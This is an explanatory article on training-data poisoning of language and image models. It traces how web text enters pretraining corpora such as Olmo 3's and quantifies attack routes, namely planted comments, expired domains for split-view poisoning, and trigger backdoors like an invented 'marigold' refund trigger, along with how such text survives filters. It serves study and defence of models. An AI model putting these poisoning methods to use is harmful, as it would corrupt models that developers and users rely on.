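# Who can poison AI training data: web publishers, raters, suppliers, users, insiders and data owners

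## What is training-data poisoning, and who touches the data along the way?

Training-data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that the resulting model behaves as the poisoner wants. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, gets its knowledge and habits from text. It is trained first on trillions of words from the web and other sources, then on a far smaller set of examples and judgements that turn it into an assistant. People wrote all of that text or ran the programs that produced it, and each of them had a chance, large or small, to change the model.

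Training-data poisoning is older than chatbots. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) traces the first case in a deep neural network to a 2017 image-recognition experiment. Researchers digitally added stickers to stop signs in the training pictures, and the model learned to misread signs with a sticker.

Poisoners have different goals. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes label flipping, where wrong labels make a model worse overall, from backdoors, which leave ordinary performance intact and produce bad behaviour only in response to a trigger. Poisoners can also use a chatbot to persuade its users. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) considers a poisoner who wants the model to pass on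 particular claims or recommendations, which requires no trigger.

### A small example

Suppose a shop fine-tunes an existing model (trains it further) on 440 written examples of good customer service. Someone secretly adds 20 examples in which the customer's message contains the word "marigold" and the reply grants a refund without questions. The resulting assistant handles refunds normally until a customer types "marigold", when it grants the refund without questions.

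That learned behaviour is a backdoor, and "marigold" is its trigger. The poison rate is 20 out of 440, or about 4.5% of examples. The shop is invented, but *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports this poison rate for a test of an attack that undoes a model's safety training. If an auditor sends 200 messages containing the trigger and the assistant pays out in 170, the attack success rate is 85%. The auditor should also send messages without the trigger, since a good backdoor doesn't change those answers.

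A poison rate depends on whether it counts examples or tokens, the word fragments in which developers measure text. If the 20 planted examples run to 100 tokens each and the honest ones to 300, the same poison makes up only 1.6% of tokens. Graf and colleagues estimate by document how much planted text gets into a corpus, but they dose their test models by token, so the two percentages can't be compared directly.

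### One model's data, from crawl to chat

Olmo 3 is a convenient model to follow because the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research non-profit, published the data for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes starting with 252.6 billion documents in 104 snapshots from Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web. Anyone who runs a website or can comment on one can add text at this stage, and nobody vets them. Software extracts the main text from each page, then rule-based filters and the removal of duplicates reduce the collection to 9.7 billion documents, which would take one person about 300 years to read at one document a second. A classifier then scores the remaining documents for quality.

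So the checks are automated, and they mostly test form. They remove spam, junk characters, repetition and text in the wrong language, so a fluent but false page can pass. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a report on another model, describes a stricter pipeline, also automated, in which fine-tuned language models score every document for factual accuracy and safety as well.

The person who planted the text controls none of these steps. According to Graf and colleagues, site owners determine whether a stranger can post on a page, Common Crawl and the model developers determine what the crawler captures, and the developers determine what the filters discard. The chance that a planted text passes all of these steps and reaches the final corpus is its inclusion probability.

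Web pages supplied 76% of the 5.9 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining corpus. Academic PDFs supplied about 14%, code from GitHub about 7%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04%. Scientists, programmers and volunteer editors therefore also contribute data at this stage. Ai2 repeated the best-scoring web text up to seven times, so a planted page that scored well would appear several times in the training data. People were involved at one point in the process, when annotators helped decide which kinds of PDF to exclude, such as bank statements. This was done to protect privacy, not to detect poisoning.

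Pretraining is followed by a shorter stage called midtraining, which here used 100 billion tokens, about one-sixtieth as many as pretraining. Other models wrote or rewrote much of the text. Nearly 6% of the midtraining data originated on Reddit. Ai2 picked academically relevant forums and had GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, turn posts and comments into multiple-choice questions. A Reddit commenter can therefore contribute to midtraining, but only through that model's paraphrase.

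The next stage is fine-tuning on written examples. The smaller of Olmo 3's two reasoning models trained on about 2.3 million examples, and about 83,000 of the prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of real people's conversations with a chatbot. Those people wrote only the prompts. Ai2 generated the answers with DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. Checks are tighter at this stage, at least where a program can check the answer. Ai2 ran candidate code against test cases and discarded answers that didn't follow their instructions. It also filtered out reasoning that reflected Chinese political values. That filter checks for slant from an upstream model, and it is about the closest the process comes to looking for someone else's influence.

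Next, a developer trains on preference data, records of which of two or more answers is better. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual account, in which people make those judgements. Many developers then use the data to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers to guide the assistant's training. Ai2 used neither human raters nor a reward model at this step for its Olmo 3 reasoning models. For each of 200,000 prompts, it took an answer from a strong model in Alibaba's Qwen family as the better one and an answer from a weak Qwen model as the worse one. It filtered the better answers by topic but not the worse ones, because it thought a bad answer might provide a useful contrast. The supplier that trained the Qwen models therefore took the place of human raters.

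The last training stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and gets a score. Ai2 used roughly 100,000 prompts. Programs checked the answers where they could, and another language model judged the open-ended ones. Anyone who can edit the prompts, the reference answers or the checking code can affect what the model learns at this stage.

Once the model is released, people's chats with it can become training data. Prompts from WildChat, a collection of chat logs from another company's bot, make up under 4% of the fine-tuning examples but about 20% of the preference prompts. Ai2 also used WildChat conversations as examples of good text when it trained the quality classifier for web pages, so people chatting with that bot had a small influence on which web pages Ai2's model was trained on.

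### Poisoning is different from planting text for a chatbot to look up

Many chatbots search the web or a company's files while they answer, which is called retrieval. A person who plants a false page where the search will find it can change the answer within minutes without changing the model.

Some authorities put both under one name. OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software security risks, includes tampering with embedding data in its guidance *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*. Embedding data is text converted into numbers, the form many retrieval systems search. He and colleagues also include attacks on retrieval databases. This grouping makes some sense for a security team, which has to worry about bad text wherever it enters, but the remedies are very different. OWASP advises keeping user-supplied information in a searchable database because an operator can adjust it there without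 retraining the model. Once a planted page is deleted from the database, the next search won't return it, whereas a poisoned model keeps its behaviour until someone retrains or repairs it.

A rough way to tell the two apart is to turn search off and ask again. If the false claim still appears, it more likely came from the training data. One page can also mislead a model through search today and enter the crawl used to train next year's model.

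### Five yardsticks

Any account of poisoning has to answer an objection from He and colleagues, who tabulated the access that published attacks assume and found that most grant the attacker the power to insert or modify part of the data. Real developers guard their data, clean it, and write or commission much of the post-training material under supervision. On this view, the literature mostly measures what attackers could do with access that nobody has shown they can get.

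That complaint is fair for post-training data inside a closed laboratory. It is much weaker for the open web, where people are expected to publish, and Graf and colleagues assume an attacker with no access to the developer's code, data or model. Either way, the objection suggests comparing attackers by their position, meaning where in the pipeline they can write and what limits come with that place. Five yardsticks cover most of the comparison.

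- Cost of access: the money, time, skill and personal risk it takes to write to the data at all.
- Stage reached: early text has to survive everything that comes after it. He and colleagues point to evidence that later preference training can wash out poison from the instruction examples. Late data has less to survive, and there is less honest data around it.
- Checks in between: the filters, reviewers and tests that stand between the person and the finished model.
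- Precision of control: whether the person can choose the exact example, its label, how often it appears and what sits beside it.
- Traceability: whether anyone could later follow a bad behaviour back to the data, and from the data to a person.

The traceability of training data varies widely between developers. Ai2 promised "full traceability back to training data" when it announced Olmo 3 in November 2025, and outsiders can at least search the data it released. Large developers typically don't release their training data, so an outsider who suspects poisoning has nothing to search. Even if an outsider finds a poisoned web page in Olmo 3's data, the page may not identify its author.

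### What "1% of the data" leaves out

Papers and headlines often describe an attacker by the share of the data that the attacker controls, such as 1%. A blogger and a laboratory engineer could both fit that description.

For the blogger, 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining corpus would mean about 39 million documents, far more than any blogger has. A blogger with 400 posts would supply about 0.00001% of the corpus, even if every post got in. The engineer needs far less material to reach 1% because later training stages use smaller datasets. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) gives the sizes for Olmo 3's predecessor: 939,000 fine-tuning examples, 378,000 preference examples and 29,900 reinforcement learning examples. One percent of those is 9,390, 3,780 and 299 examples, and an engineer could write the 299 in a week.

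| Yardstick | Blogger | Laboratory engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of access | A web address and some evenings | Getting hired, then risking the job and possibly prosecution |
| Stage reached | Pretraining, or midtraining in paraphrase | Any stage the engineer has permission to edit |
| Checks in between | Crawler, filters, deduplication, quality scores, all later training | Whatever code review and access limits the laboratory keeps |
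| Precision of control | The words, but not whether or how often the model trains on them | Examples, labels, quantity and timing, perhaps with trial runs |
| Traceability | Often a web address, not always a name | Possibly a log entry with the engineer's name on it |

The engineer can also attack the model without poisoned data by changing the training procedure itself, for example the formula that defines what counts as an error. Fendley and colleagues call this model poisoning to distinguish it from data poisoning, and it can't be measured as a percentage of the data.

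The blogger could still do harm. Earlier research that Graf and colleagues cite found that about 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor, whatever the size of the model or its training set. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, that would be one document in 15 million. If the finding holds at that scale, a blogger could have enough text to plant one. The main difficulty would be getting the text through the filters, whereas an engineer mainly has to get past colleagues.

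### Six groups who can write to the data

Web publishers post text publicly, on their own pages or other people's, and range from a single blogger to a government with a news agency. Annotators and raters write example answers or judge which answer is better, usually for pay. Data suppliers sell, assemble or host datasets that developers take in bulk, and OWASP's advice to vet data vendors rigorously applies to them. Users contribute training data whenever a developer includes their conversations, ratings or corrections in the next round of training. Insiders are the employees and contractors with permission to change the data, the code or both. Data owners, such as artists and website operators, spoil their own work as training data before a crawler collects it, and most would be content if the developer left it alone.

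## How does an ordinary web page get into a pretraining corpus?

Two organisations have to select a new web page before it enters a pretraining corpus. The operator of a crawler, a program that downloads web pages in bulk, decides which pages to fetch, and a model developer decides which of those pages to train on. For most models whose developers disclose their sources, the operator is Common Crawl. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) reports that more than 80% of the tokens for GPT-3, the model behind the first ChatGPT, came from Common Crawl's archive. Common Crawl claims to supply 70–90% of the training tokens of nearly all large language models. It has an interest in a high figure, but Olmo 3's web share of 76% falls within that range.

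Imagine a blogger who has just opened a site with 400 posts. No other site links to it yet.

### Getting onto the crawler's list

Common Crawl keeps a database of web addresses, which held 25 billion in August 2023. For each monthly crawl, it picks about 4 billion of them to try and collects about 3 billion pages. The blog must first be in this database before it can be picked.

Nagel (2023), then the archive's crawl engineer, listed three sources of addresses in *Common Crawl*. About 4 billion come from links in the previous crawl. Another 1.5 billion come from a one-day crawl that starts at the homepages of 40 million sites. The other 4 billion come from sitemaps, files in which site owners list their own pages. A sitemap doesn't remove the blogger's need for links, because the crawler needs a site's address before it can look for a sitemap there, and it samples sitemaps consistently only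 for high-ranking domains.

The crawler probably won't find the blog if no other pages link to it, however good the posts are. A single link from a page the crawler already visits can be enough, unless the link has a "nofollow" label, which publishers use to ask crawlers to ignore a link.

### Harmonic centrality and the page budget

Once an address is in the database, its chances depend largely on links to its domain. (A domain is a registered name such as example.org, which can contain many hosts, such as blog.example.org.) Since 2017 Common Crawl has ranked domains by harmonic centrality, which measures how few links separate a domain from all the others. The score of a domain x is

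H(x) = Σ 1 / d(y, x)

where the sum runs over every other domain y, and d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from y to x. A domain that links directly to x adds 1 to the score, a domain two links away adds 1/2, and a domain with no path to x adds nothing. PageRank, the measure that Google made famous, gives more weight to links from important sites. Harmonic centrality looks only at distance, and Common Crawl's staff told Baack that it is better at avoiding spam.

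The source of a link still matters, because it determines how close all the other domains are. Suppose that 20 domains link directly to a magazine, 500 more are two links away and another 5,000 are three links away. The magazine scores 20 + 250 + 1,667, or about 1,937. If it then links to the new blog, all of those domains gain a path to the blog that is one link longer, and the blog scores 1 + 10 + 167 + 1,250, or about 1,428. These numbers are invented, but they show how one link from a well-connected site can lift a newcomer most of the way to that site's score. The blog's budget depends on its rank, however, and it would still rank below the magazine, possibly by millions of places.

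The budget caps how many addresses Common Crawl will take from a domain. In 2022, according to Nagel, the top domains could supply up to 35 million addresses each. A domain that ranked below 64 millionth, or that the crawler had never seen, could supply 1,000, with at most 800 from any one host. Common Crawl may have changed those limits since. The blog's 400 posts would fit within them. Someone who filled a new domain with 100,000 machine-written pages would get at most 1,000 of them into a crawl, which is still more than the roughly 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in some experiments. But if a developer's filters then discarded 90% of those 1,000 pages, only 100 would remain from that crawl.

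Nagel explained how Common Crawl chooses pages in a mailing-list reply to Thrush (2022), *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*. Each address starts with a score based on its domain's rank. It gains points for every day since the crawler last fetched it, and more if the crawler has never seen it. It loses points the longer it has been since the crawler last saw a link to it, and also if the page turned out to be dead. The crawler skips everything below a threshold and takes the rest in order of score until each host or domain reaches its limit. Baack adds that the threshold moves with a monthly quota. Common Crawl deletes any address it hasn't come across for 13 months from its database.

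A new link may take months to count, because Common Crawl computes its rankings from three monthly crawls and uses them to guide the next three. Site owners can look up their domain's rank with a public tool described in Common Crawl's *Web Graph Statistics Gets a Proper Upgrade* (2026). But the database of addresses is private, as Nagel confirmed to Stegrell (2023) in another mailing-list thread, *Mixture of questions*. So the blogger can find out that Common Crawl fetched a page, but not that a page is still waiting to be fetched.

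### Crawl coverage and quality

*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026), a study from inside Common Crawl, found that Common Crawl doesn't fetch a larger share of pages from better sites. For each of 5.65 million hosts in a crawl from early 2024, the study compared the share of known pages that Common Crawl had fetched with the share of fetched pages that passed the quality filter of GneissWeb, an IBM dataset. The rank correlation was −0.08, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Five other crawls from 2021 to 2024 gave similar results. Common Crawl had fetched nearly all the known pages of most hosts, so there was little variation in coverage for quality to explain.

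The crawler doesn't check whether the blogger's posts are any good, and once it visits a small site, it will probably fetch most of the pages there that it has URLs for. This mostly helps the blogger, and it helps someone planting text just as much.

Common Crawl could come to rely less on links when choosing pages. Ostendorff simulated a crawler that fetches three pages from each host, scores them, and crawls further only where the scores are high. It collected up to 7.8 times as many high-quality pages per fetch as a crawler that went equally deep everywhere. In *CRAW4LLM*, Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025) simulated a crawler that ranks individual pages by a quality score. They estimated that it needed only 21% as many pages as a link-based crawler to train an equally good model. Both studies used previously crawled pages, so neither shows how well its method would work on the live web. If Common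 Crawl adopted either method, a page's chances of being crawled would depend less on other people's links and more on its author's text, which would help both good new sites and poisoners who write well.

### Sites that stay and sites that come and go

A site in one crawl may be missing from the next. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, also from Common Crawl, used 51 crawls from 2020 to 2025 to estimate how much the set of domains changes. They first assumed that all domains behave alike, with each crawl capturing a fraction c of the available domains and a fraction α of the available domains surviving until the next crawl. No pair of values for c and α could explain both the overlap between crawls and the rate at which new domains appeared.

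The model fit much better once they added a permanent core. The expected share of available domains that a crawl captures again Δt crawls later is then

κ + (1 − κ) · c · α^Δt

where κ is the share of domains in the core, and c and α describe only the others, which Paris and colleagues call the shell. Both kinds of evidence put κ at about 0.4. In other words, about 40% of domains appear in every crawl and the rest come and go. This is an estimate from a model that allows for only two kinds of domain, not a count, and the remaining errors suggest that the shell is itself a mixture.

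The new blog starts in the shell, so it may be missing from the crawl that a developer uses. But developers often combine many crawls (Olmo 3 drew on 104), and one capture can be enough. Common Crawl also keeps its old crawls, so a planted page can end up in a new model's training data years after its author deletes it.

### Blocking crawlers with robots.txt

Before Common Crawl's crawler fetches a page, it reads the site's robots.txt, a text file in which the owner states which crawlers may visit which parts of the site. The crawler obeys this file. As of 2023, it also waited at least five seconds between requests to the same host. Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, so another crawler could ignore it.

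Many owners now use robots.txt to keep their work out of AI training. The New York Times blocks Common Crawl from most or all of its pages, according to Baack, and Facebook blocked it long before the dispute over AI began. In the year to April 2024, new restrictions covered an estimated 5% or more of all tokens in three major open corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, and 25% or more of the tokens from their most important domains. Owners restricted OpenAI's crawlers much more than those of other developers. These numbers are over two years old, and blocking was increasing at the time. Common Crawl warns that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented in its crawls, because it respects robots.txt and tries not to overload servers.

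People who plant text for crawlers to pick up will leave their pages open, so when other sites block crawlers, the corpus loses honest text and keeps the planted text. The effect is small over a whole corpus. If 5% of the honest text disappears, planted text rises from 0.001% of the tokens to about 0.00105%. The increase could be much larger on a narrow subject where most of the reputable sources block crawlers.

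### From HTML to text

Common Crawl saves the HTML that the server sends. In 2023 it cut pages off after one mebibyte, roughly a million characters of English, which is far longer than most blog posts. It doesn't save a page's images or style sheets, and it rarely collects PDFs. It also usually misses text that a script loads after the page opens, such as some comment sections.

The developer then has to separate the post from everything around it. Common Crawl supplies text files, but they include menus, headers and footers, so a developer who wants only the main text has to extract it from the HTML. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that 58% of the pages Common Crawl captured between January 2019 and August 2026 yielded at least 500 characters of main text. The others included login pages and pages with little besides navigation.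 A blog of ordinary written posts should have a larger share of pages that reach 500 characters, though that minimum was chosen for the study and developers set different ones.

### Rules, languages and quality scores

Language filters can remove a large part of the crawl. English accounted for about 47% of pages in 2022, according to Nagel, and Baack notes that the most popular filtered versions of Common Crawl keep only English. Those versions would exclude a blog in Finnish, but a developer who wants text in many languages might keep it.

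Hand-written rules then filter the text by length, symbols or the frequency of common words. One rule keeps only lines that end in a punctuation mark. C4, Google's filtered version of Common Crawl, also removed any page that contained a word from a public list of obscenities. The list mainly targeted pornography, but the filter removed harmless pages from LGBTQIA+ communities too.

Quality classifiers are harder to predict. A developer collects examples of text it considers good, trains a small program to recognise similar text, and discards pages that score too low. For Pile-CC, another filtered version of Common Crawl, the good examples were pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted at least three times. Its developers set the cutoff to get the amount of text they needed, so the same page could pass or fail depending on how much they wanted.

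Different classifiers can also give the same page very different scores. Ostendorff compared the scores of 462,494 documents and found a correlation of −0.46 between DCLM, the classifier from an academic data project, and one of Nvidia's Nemotron classifiers, so pages that scored well on one tended to score badly on the other. DCLM gave English-language hosts a median score of 0.0005 and other hosts 0.29, although its training examples were in English. A "quality" score is a guess about how useful a page will be for training and doesn't measure whether the page is true.

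Does a new site start at a disadvantage here? Ostendorff scored about 3 million documents from 532,628 hosts with ten classifiers and calculated how much of the variation in scores lay between hosts:

share between hosts = variance between hosts / (variance between hosts + variance within hosts)

A value of 1 would mean that all pages on a host get the same score, and a value of 0 would mean that knowing the host doesn't help predict a page's score. The results ranged from 0.43 to 0.62, so about half of the variation in scores was between hosts. The scores of just three pages predicted those of the rest of the site moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.53.

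These classifiers use only a page's text, not its address or the number of sites that link to it, so they don't penalize a site for being unknown. Pages on one site probably get similar scores because they share a subject, a language and often an author. Some developers block listed domains, but otherwise a site's reputation mainly affects crawling. Once the crawler has fetched the new site's 400 posts, they will tend to pass or fail together based on their text. The measurement covers only hosts with at least three documents in the sample, so it is less informative about a site with a single page.

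### Duplicates and rewriting

Developers remove duplicate pages, and often near-identical pages and repeated passages. If the blogger posts the same article on 50 sites, the corpus may contain only one copy. This limits what a poisoner can achieve by copying and pasting.

Some developers also use a language model to rewrite pages. Ai2 did this with Reddit posts, and Nvidia included rephrased web text in its Nemotron-CC pretraining corpus. Rewriting is probably more effective against some kinds of poison than others. A paraphrase may break a backdoor that depends on an exact string of characters but could preserve a false claim about a product or a politician.

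### How many pages survive

Yu and colleagues note that developers often discard over 90% of the raw data they get from the web, citing DCLM and FineWeb, two large open datasets, among their examples. Dolma 3, the dataset behind Olmo 3, went from 252.6 billion documents to 9.7 billion, or 3.8% of the original number, before the quality classifier ran.

The 3.8% understates an individual page's chances because Common Crawl fetches many pages repeatedly. About half of the addresses in a monthly crawl have appeared before. Nagel counted 240 billion captures but only 70 billion different addresses in the whole archive in 2023. If the same ratio holds for the 104 crawls behind Dolma 3, they contained about 74 billion different addresses, and the 9.7 billion surviving documents equal about 13% of that number. This is a rough estimate, since different addresses can hold the same text and one address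 can hold different text over time.

GneissWeb's filter kept a median of 4% of the pages on hosts that Common Crawl had crawled almost completely, which were the majority, and 20% on the least-crawled hosts. Each of these rates is a share of a different set of pages, so multiplying them would count some losses twice.

### A well-linked site and an unlinked one

The table compares the new blog with a second site that also has 400 posts of similar quality but has links from many other domains. All the numbers are assumptions.

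| Step | Well-linked site | Unlinked site |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on the site | 400 | 400 |
| Chance that the crawler finds the site | 100% | 2% |
| Share of posts it fetches if it finds the site | 90% | 90% |
| Share of fetched posts with enough text | 95% | 95% |
| Share of those that survive filters and deduplication | 10% | 10% |
| Average number of posts in the corpus | 34 | 0.7 |

The fetching rate is the same for both blogs because 400 posts fit within even the smallest budget from 2022, so the whole difference comes from discovery. The unlinked blog's average of 0.7 posts is a little misleading, because the blog has a 98% chance of contributing nothing and a 2% chance of contributing about as much as the other blog. If one link from another site raised its chance of discovery to 80%, its average would rise to 27 posts.

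The 10% is the least certain assumption. Posts on one site tend to get similar scores, so the classifier might keep half the posts from a site whose style scores well and none from another. Even a site's author can't tell in advance which will happen unless the developer has published the filters.

### AI-written pages are now common

Many of the pages that go through these steps contain text written or edited by AI. Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls and ran one AI-text detector on all of them and a second on the English ones. Detectors flag some human writing and miss some AI writing, so the researchers estimated the error rates from labelled texts and from crawls before 2022, when they assumed there was very little AI text. After correcting for these errors, they estimated that in August 2026, 24% of pages with enough text to analyse contained AI-generated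 or AI-edited text. That share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

The share of pages containing AI text was highest on obscure sites. The researchers grouped domains into six tiers by PageRank. In the most central tier, which includes sites such as the Internet Archive and Harvard, 11.6% of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% in the least central. The share was 29.5% on .com domains but about 6% on .gov and .edu. The two least central tiers also contained about 70% of the pages, so obscure sites make up most of what Common Crawl collects.

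These figures describe the crawl before developers filter it, and the share of AI text in a finished training corpus could be higher or lower. But crawlers now commonly find unknown blogs with fluent machine-written posts, and a developer who treated AI text as a sign of poisoning would have to suspect a quarter of the usable pages.

### Private crawlers and licensed text

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have their own crawlers, so Common Crawl's budgets and rankings don't apply to those crawls. The companies don't publish comparable figures on how they choose sites, how many pages they take, or how much they discard. Baack notes that OpenAI stopped disclosing its pretraining data with GPT-4 and Meta did the same with Llama 2, both for competitive reasons.

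Some text also enters a corpus without being crawled. Developers download Wikipedia, scientific papers and out-of-copyright books in bulk, and some have licensed material from news publishers and Reddit. A Wikipedia page can therefore enter a corpus even if Common Crawl misses it. When companies announce licensing deals, they rarely disclose how much of the text goes into pretraining or which filters the developer applies.

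A site owner can check the server's logs for crawlers that identify themselves. The logs show that a crawler fetched a page, but not whether anyone trained a model on it.

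## How can an attacker use other people's pages, Wikipedia and expired domains?

A crawler may never find a new website, so an attacker can instead write on pages that crawlers already visit, or take over a web address that developers already download from. Researchers have measured three such routes: comment sections, expired domains that image datasets still link to, and Wikipedia edits timed just before the site's regular backups. They avoided poisoning anyone's data, so their figures are estimates of what an attacker could do.

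### Comments on other people's pages

Many blogs and news sites print readers' comments under the article. Common Crawl usually saves those comments along with the rest of the page, so if the page enters a training corpus, the comments can enter with it. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a planted comment would get that far. Their method, which they call HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

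P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each factor counts only the pages that passed the step before.

For the first factor, they searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl for signs of a comment system and found them on 3.4%. For the second, they replaced the real comments on saved copies of such pages with their own, then ran the program Ai2 used to extract text for Olmo 3. Their comments were short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, and the program kept 71.9% of them. For the third, they ran the extracted pages through Ai2's filters, and about 5.5% passed.

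The product is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.) To get n planted documents into the corpus, an attacker has to try n/p pages, where p is this probability. Planting about 250 documents, which may be enough for a backdoor, would take about 190,000 pages.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Pages the attacker tries | | 190,000 |
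| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 6,460 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 4,640 |
| Page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 1,340 |
| Page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 540 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 250 |

Most of the 190,000 pages have no comment section, and a program could skip them. The attacker would therefore post only about 6,500 comments, which automated commenting could easily handle.

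The filters do little to stop planted comments because they accept or reject whole pages, and a 37-word comment under a long article barely changes the page's score. Graf and colleagues found no significant difference between the pass rates of pages with planted comments (5.5%) and pages with their original comments (7.2%). They also had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, reword the planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had passed. This didn't raise the pass rate significantly, probably because a page's chances depend mostly on the article.

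Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is more than Wikipedia's share of Olmo 3's pretraining corpus, which is 0.067% of documents. But an attacker would reach 0.13% only by commenting on every page that has a comment section, which would take about 100 million comments in a crawl of 3 billion pages. The 0.13% figure is therefore an upper limit for this method and a poor guide to what one attacker is likely to achieve.

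### How far off the comment estimate could be

Graf and colleagues checked that posting works on their own copies of WordPress, the most common blogging software, with default settings that let anyone comment. They didn't post on real websites because that could have harmed the sites and their readers. Real sites may have spam filters or moderators that don't show up in a saved page. If these blocked nine in ten comments, the attacker would have to post 65,000 instead of 6,500.

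Many sites also require an account. In a larger count from the same crawl, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment systems, or 23%, let people post without one. If the attacker could use only those, 250 surviving documents would take about 840,000 pages rather than 190,000. The comment also has to stay up until the crawler next visits, and the crawler may never return to an old page.

The choice of filters could matter even more. Graf and colleagues tested only Ai2's pipeline. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,904 unfiltered Common Crawl pages through three others. C4's filters kept 15.3%, FineWeb's 8.7% and DCLM's 0.2%. If pages with planted comments passed at those rates instead of 5.5%, an attacker would have to try about 67,000 pages to get 250 documents past C4's filters and about 5 million to get the same number past DCLM's. These figures are rough, because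 pages with comments may differ from other pages and 0.2% of that sample is only about four pages. But they suggest that the estimate of 190,000 pages could be too high or far too low for a developer who uses different filters, and the large companies don't publish theirs.

### Why advertisements don't work

Advertising networks also let strangers put content on other people's pages, often without the site owner approving each advertisement. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages from the same crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty. An automatic auction fills each slot only after a browser has run the page's scripts, and Common Crawl doesn't run them.

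Some other crawlers run scripts, so Graf and colleagues loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser. Most advertising slots now filled, but 76% of them held the advertisement in an iframe, a separate embedded page whose contents browsers keep apart from the surrounding page's text. Another 5.6% put text on the page itself, but none of it came from advertisers. It was either Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray code. Advertising networks isolate advertisements from the host page for other reasons, and this also keeps them out of training data. Sponsored articles are not isolated this way, but a site owner has to approve them, so they would be hard to place on thousands of sites.

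### Which planted text survives rewriting

Graf and colleagues tested how rewriting by a language model affects poison. They planted four kinds of text in pages that had passed Ai2's filters, then used GPT-4o mini to paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

Rewriting removed nearly all of the most artificial text. Random characters following a trigger survived in 1.2% of documents, and answers that repeated the question word for word survived in 1.0%. When the planted text was an unsafe answer to a question containing a trigger, the unsafe content survived in 70% of documents, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%. Claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%.

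Rewriting is a good defence against backdoors, because the model can't learn to respond to a trigger that has been removed from the text. At a survival rate of 6.7%, the attacker would have to try nearly 3 million pages instead of 190,000. Rewriting is a poor defence against someone who wants a model to repeat a claim about a carmaker or a vaccine, since about two-thirds of such claims get through. It also requires running a language model over every page, which is expensive at the scale of the web.

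### Treating comments separately

A developer could strip out comments before extracting the text, or filter them more strictly than the article. Graf and colleagues also suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing captures of the same page over time to flag newly added comments. All of these measures would lose some honest text, and on a page about fixing a dishwasher the comments may be the most useful part. These measures don't seem to be standard practice. Graf and colleagues say current pipelines work mainly on whole documents, without separating what the site's owner wrote from what visitors added.

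Site owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post, or moderating comments. Many already want to keep out spam for their readers' sake. WordPress runs on about 85% of pages with comment systems, so a stricter default setting in WordPress could protect a large share of these pages at once.

### Expired domains in image datasets

A developer who uses one of Common Crawl's old crawls gets each page as it stood when the crawler fetched it. Many large image datasets instead contain only links to images, with captions. LAION-400M, for example, is a public list of about 400 million image links and captions, and anyone who wants to train on it has to download the images from the original sites. Publishers release only the links because storing the images would be expensive and could cause copyright or privacy problems. According to *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), the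 curator usually extracts image links and captions from Common Crawl, downloads the images to filter them, and then releases only the links and captions.

Two people can therefore download the same dataset and get different images. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) named the resulting attack split-view poisoning. Whoever controls a web address can replace the image after the curator has checked it, while the caption in the list stays the same. The person in control may also change, because anyone can register a domain name once its holder stops paying for it.

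In 2022, Carlini and colleagues checked every domain in ten datasets to see which had expired. Expired domains hosted 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M and 1.51% of those in COYO-700M, a similar dataset with almost 750 million images. By buying the domains with the lowest cost per image first, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either dataset (about 41,000 images in LAION-400M or 75,000 in COYO-700M) for $60 a year at 2023 prices.

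Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had expired. In PubFig, a 2010 collection of celebrity faces, 6.5% of the images were on expired domains. But even on the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000 in total, because domains had expired during the nearly one year its curators spent collecting it.

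### What control of 0.01% could do

An attacker who controls only the image can't write its caption, but can choose which images to replace based on the captions they already have. Carlini and colleagues picked addresses whose captions contained a chosen word, such as "apple", and put the same unrelated picture at all of them. A model trained on the result should learn to call that picture an apple.

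They tested this on a private copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images for each target, or one image in 400,000. The trained model gave the planted label to six of ten chosen pictures. In a second test, they tried to make a safety filter flag ten harmless pictures as "not safe for work", and it flagged nine. Ten pictures per test are too few to give a precise success rate, but the attack clearly can work. The attacker's $60 would buy about 40 times as many images as one target needs, though many would have the wrong captions. The domains needed for each set of ten pictures would have cost up to $1,000.

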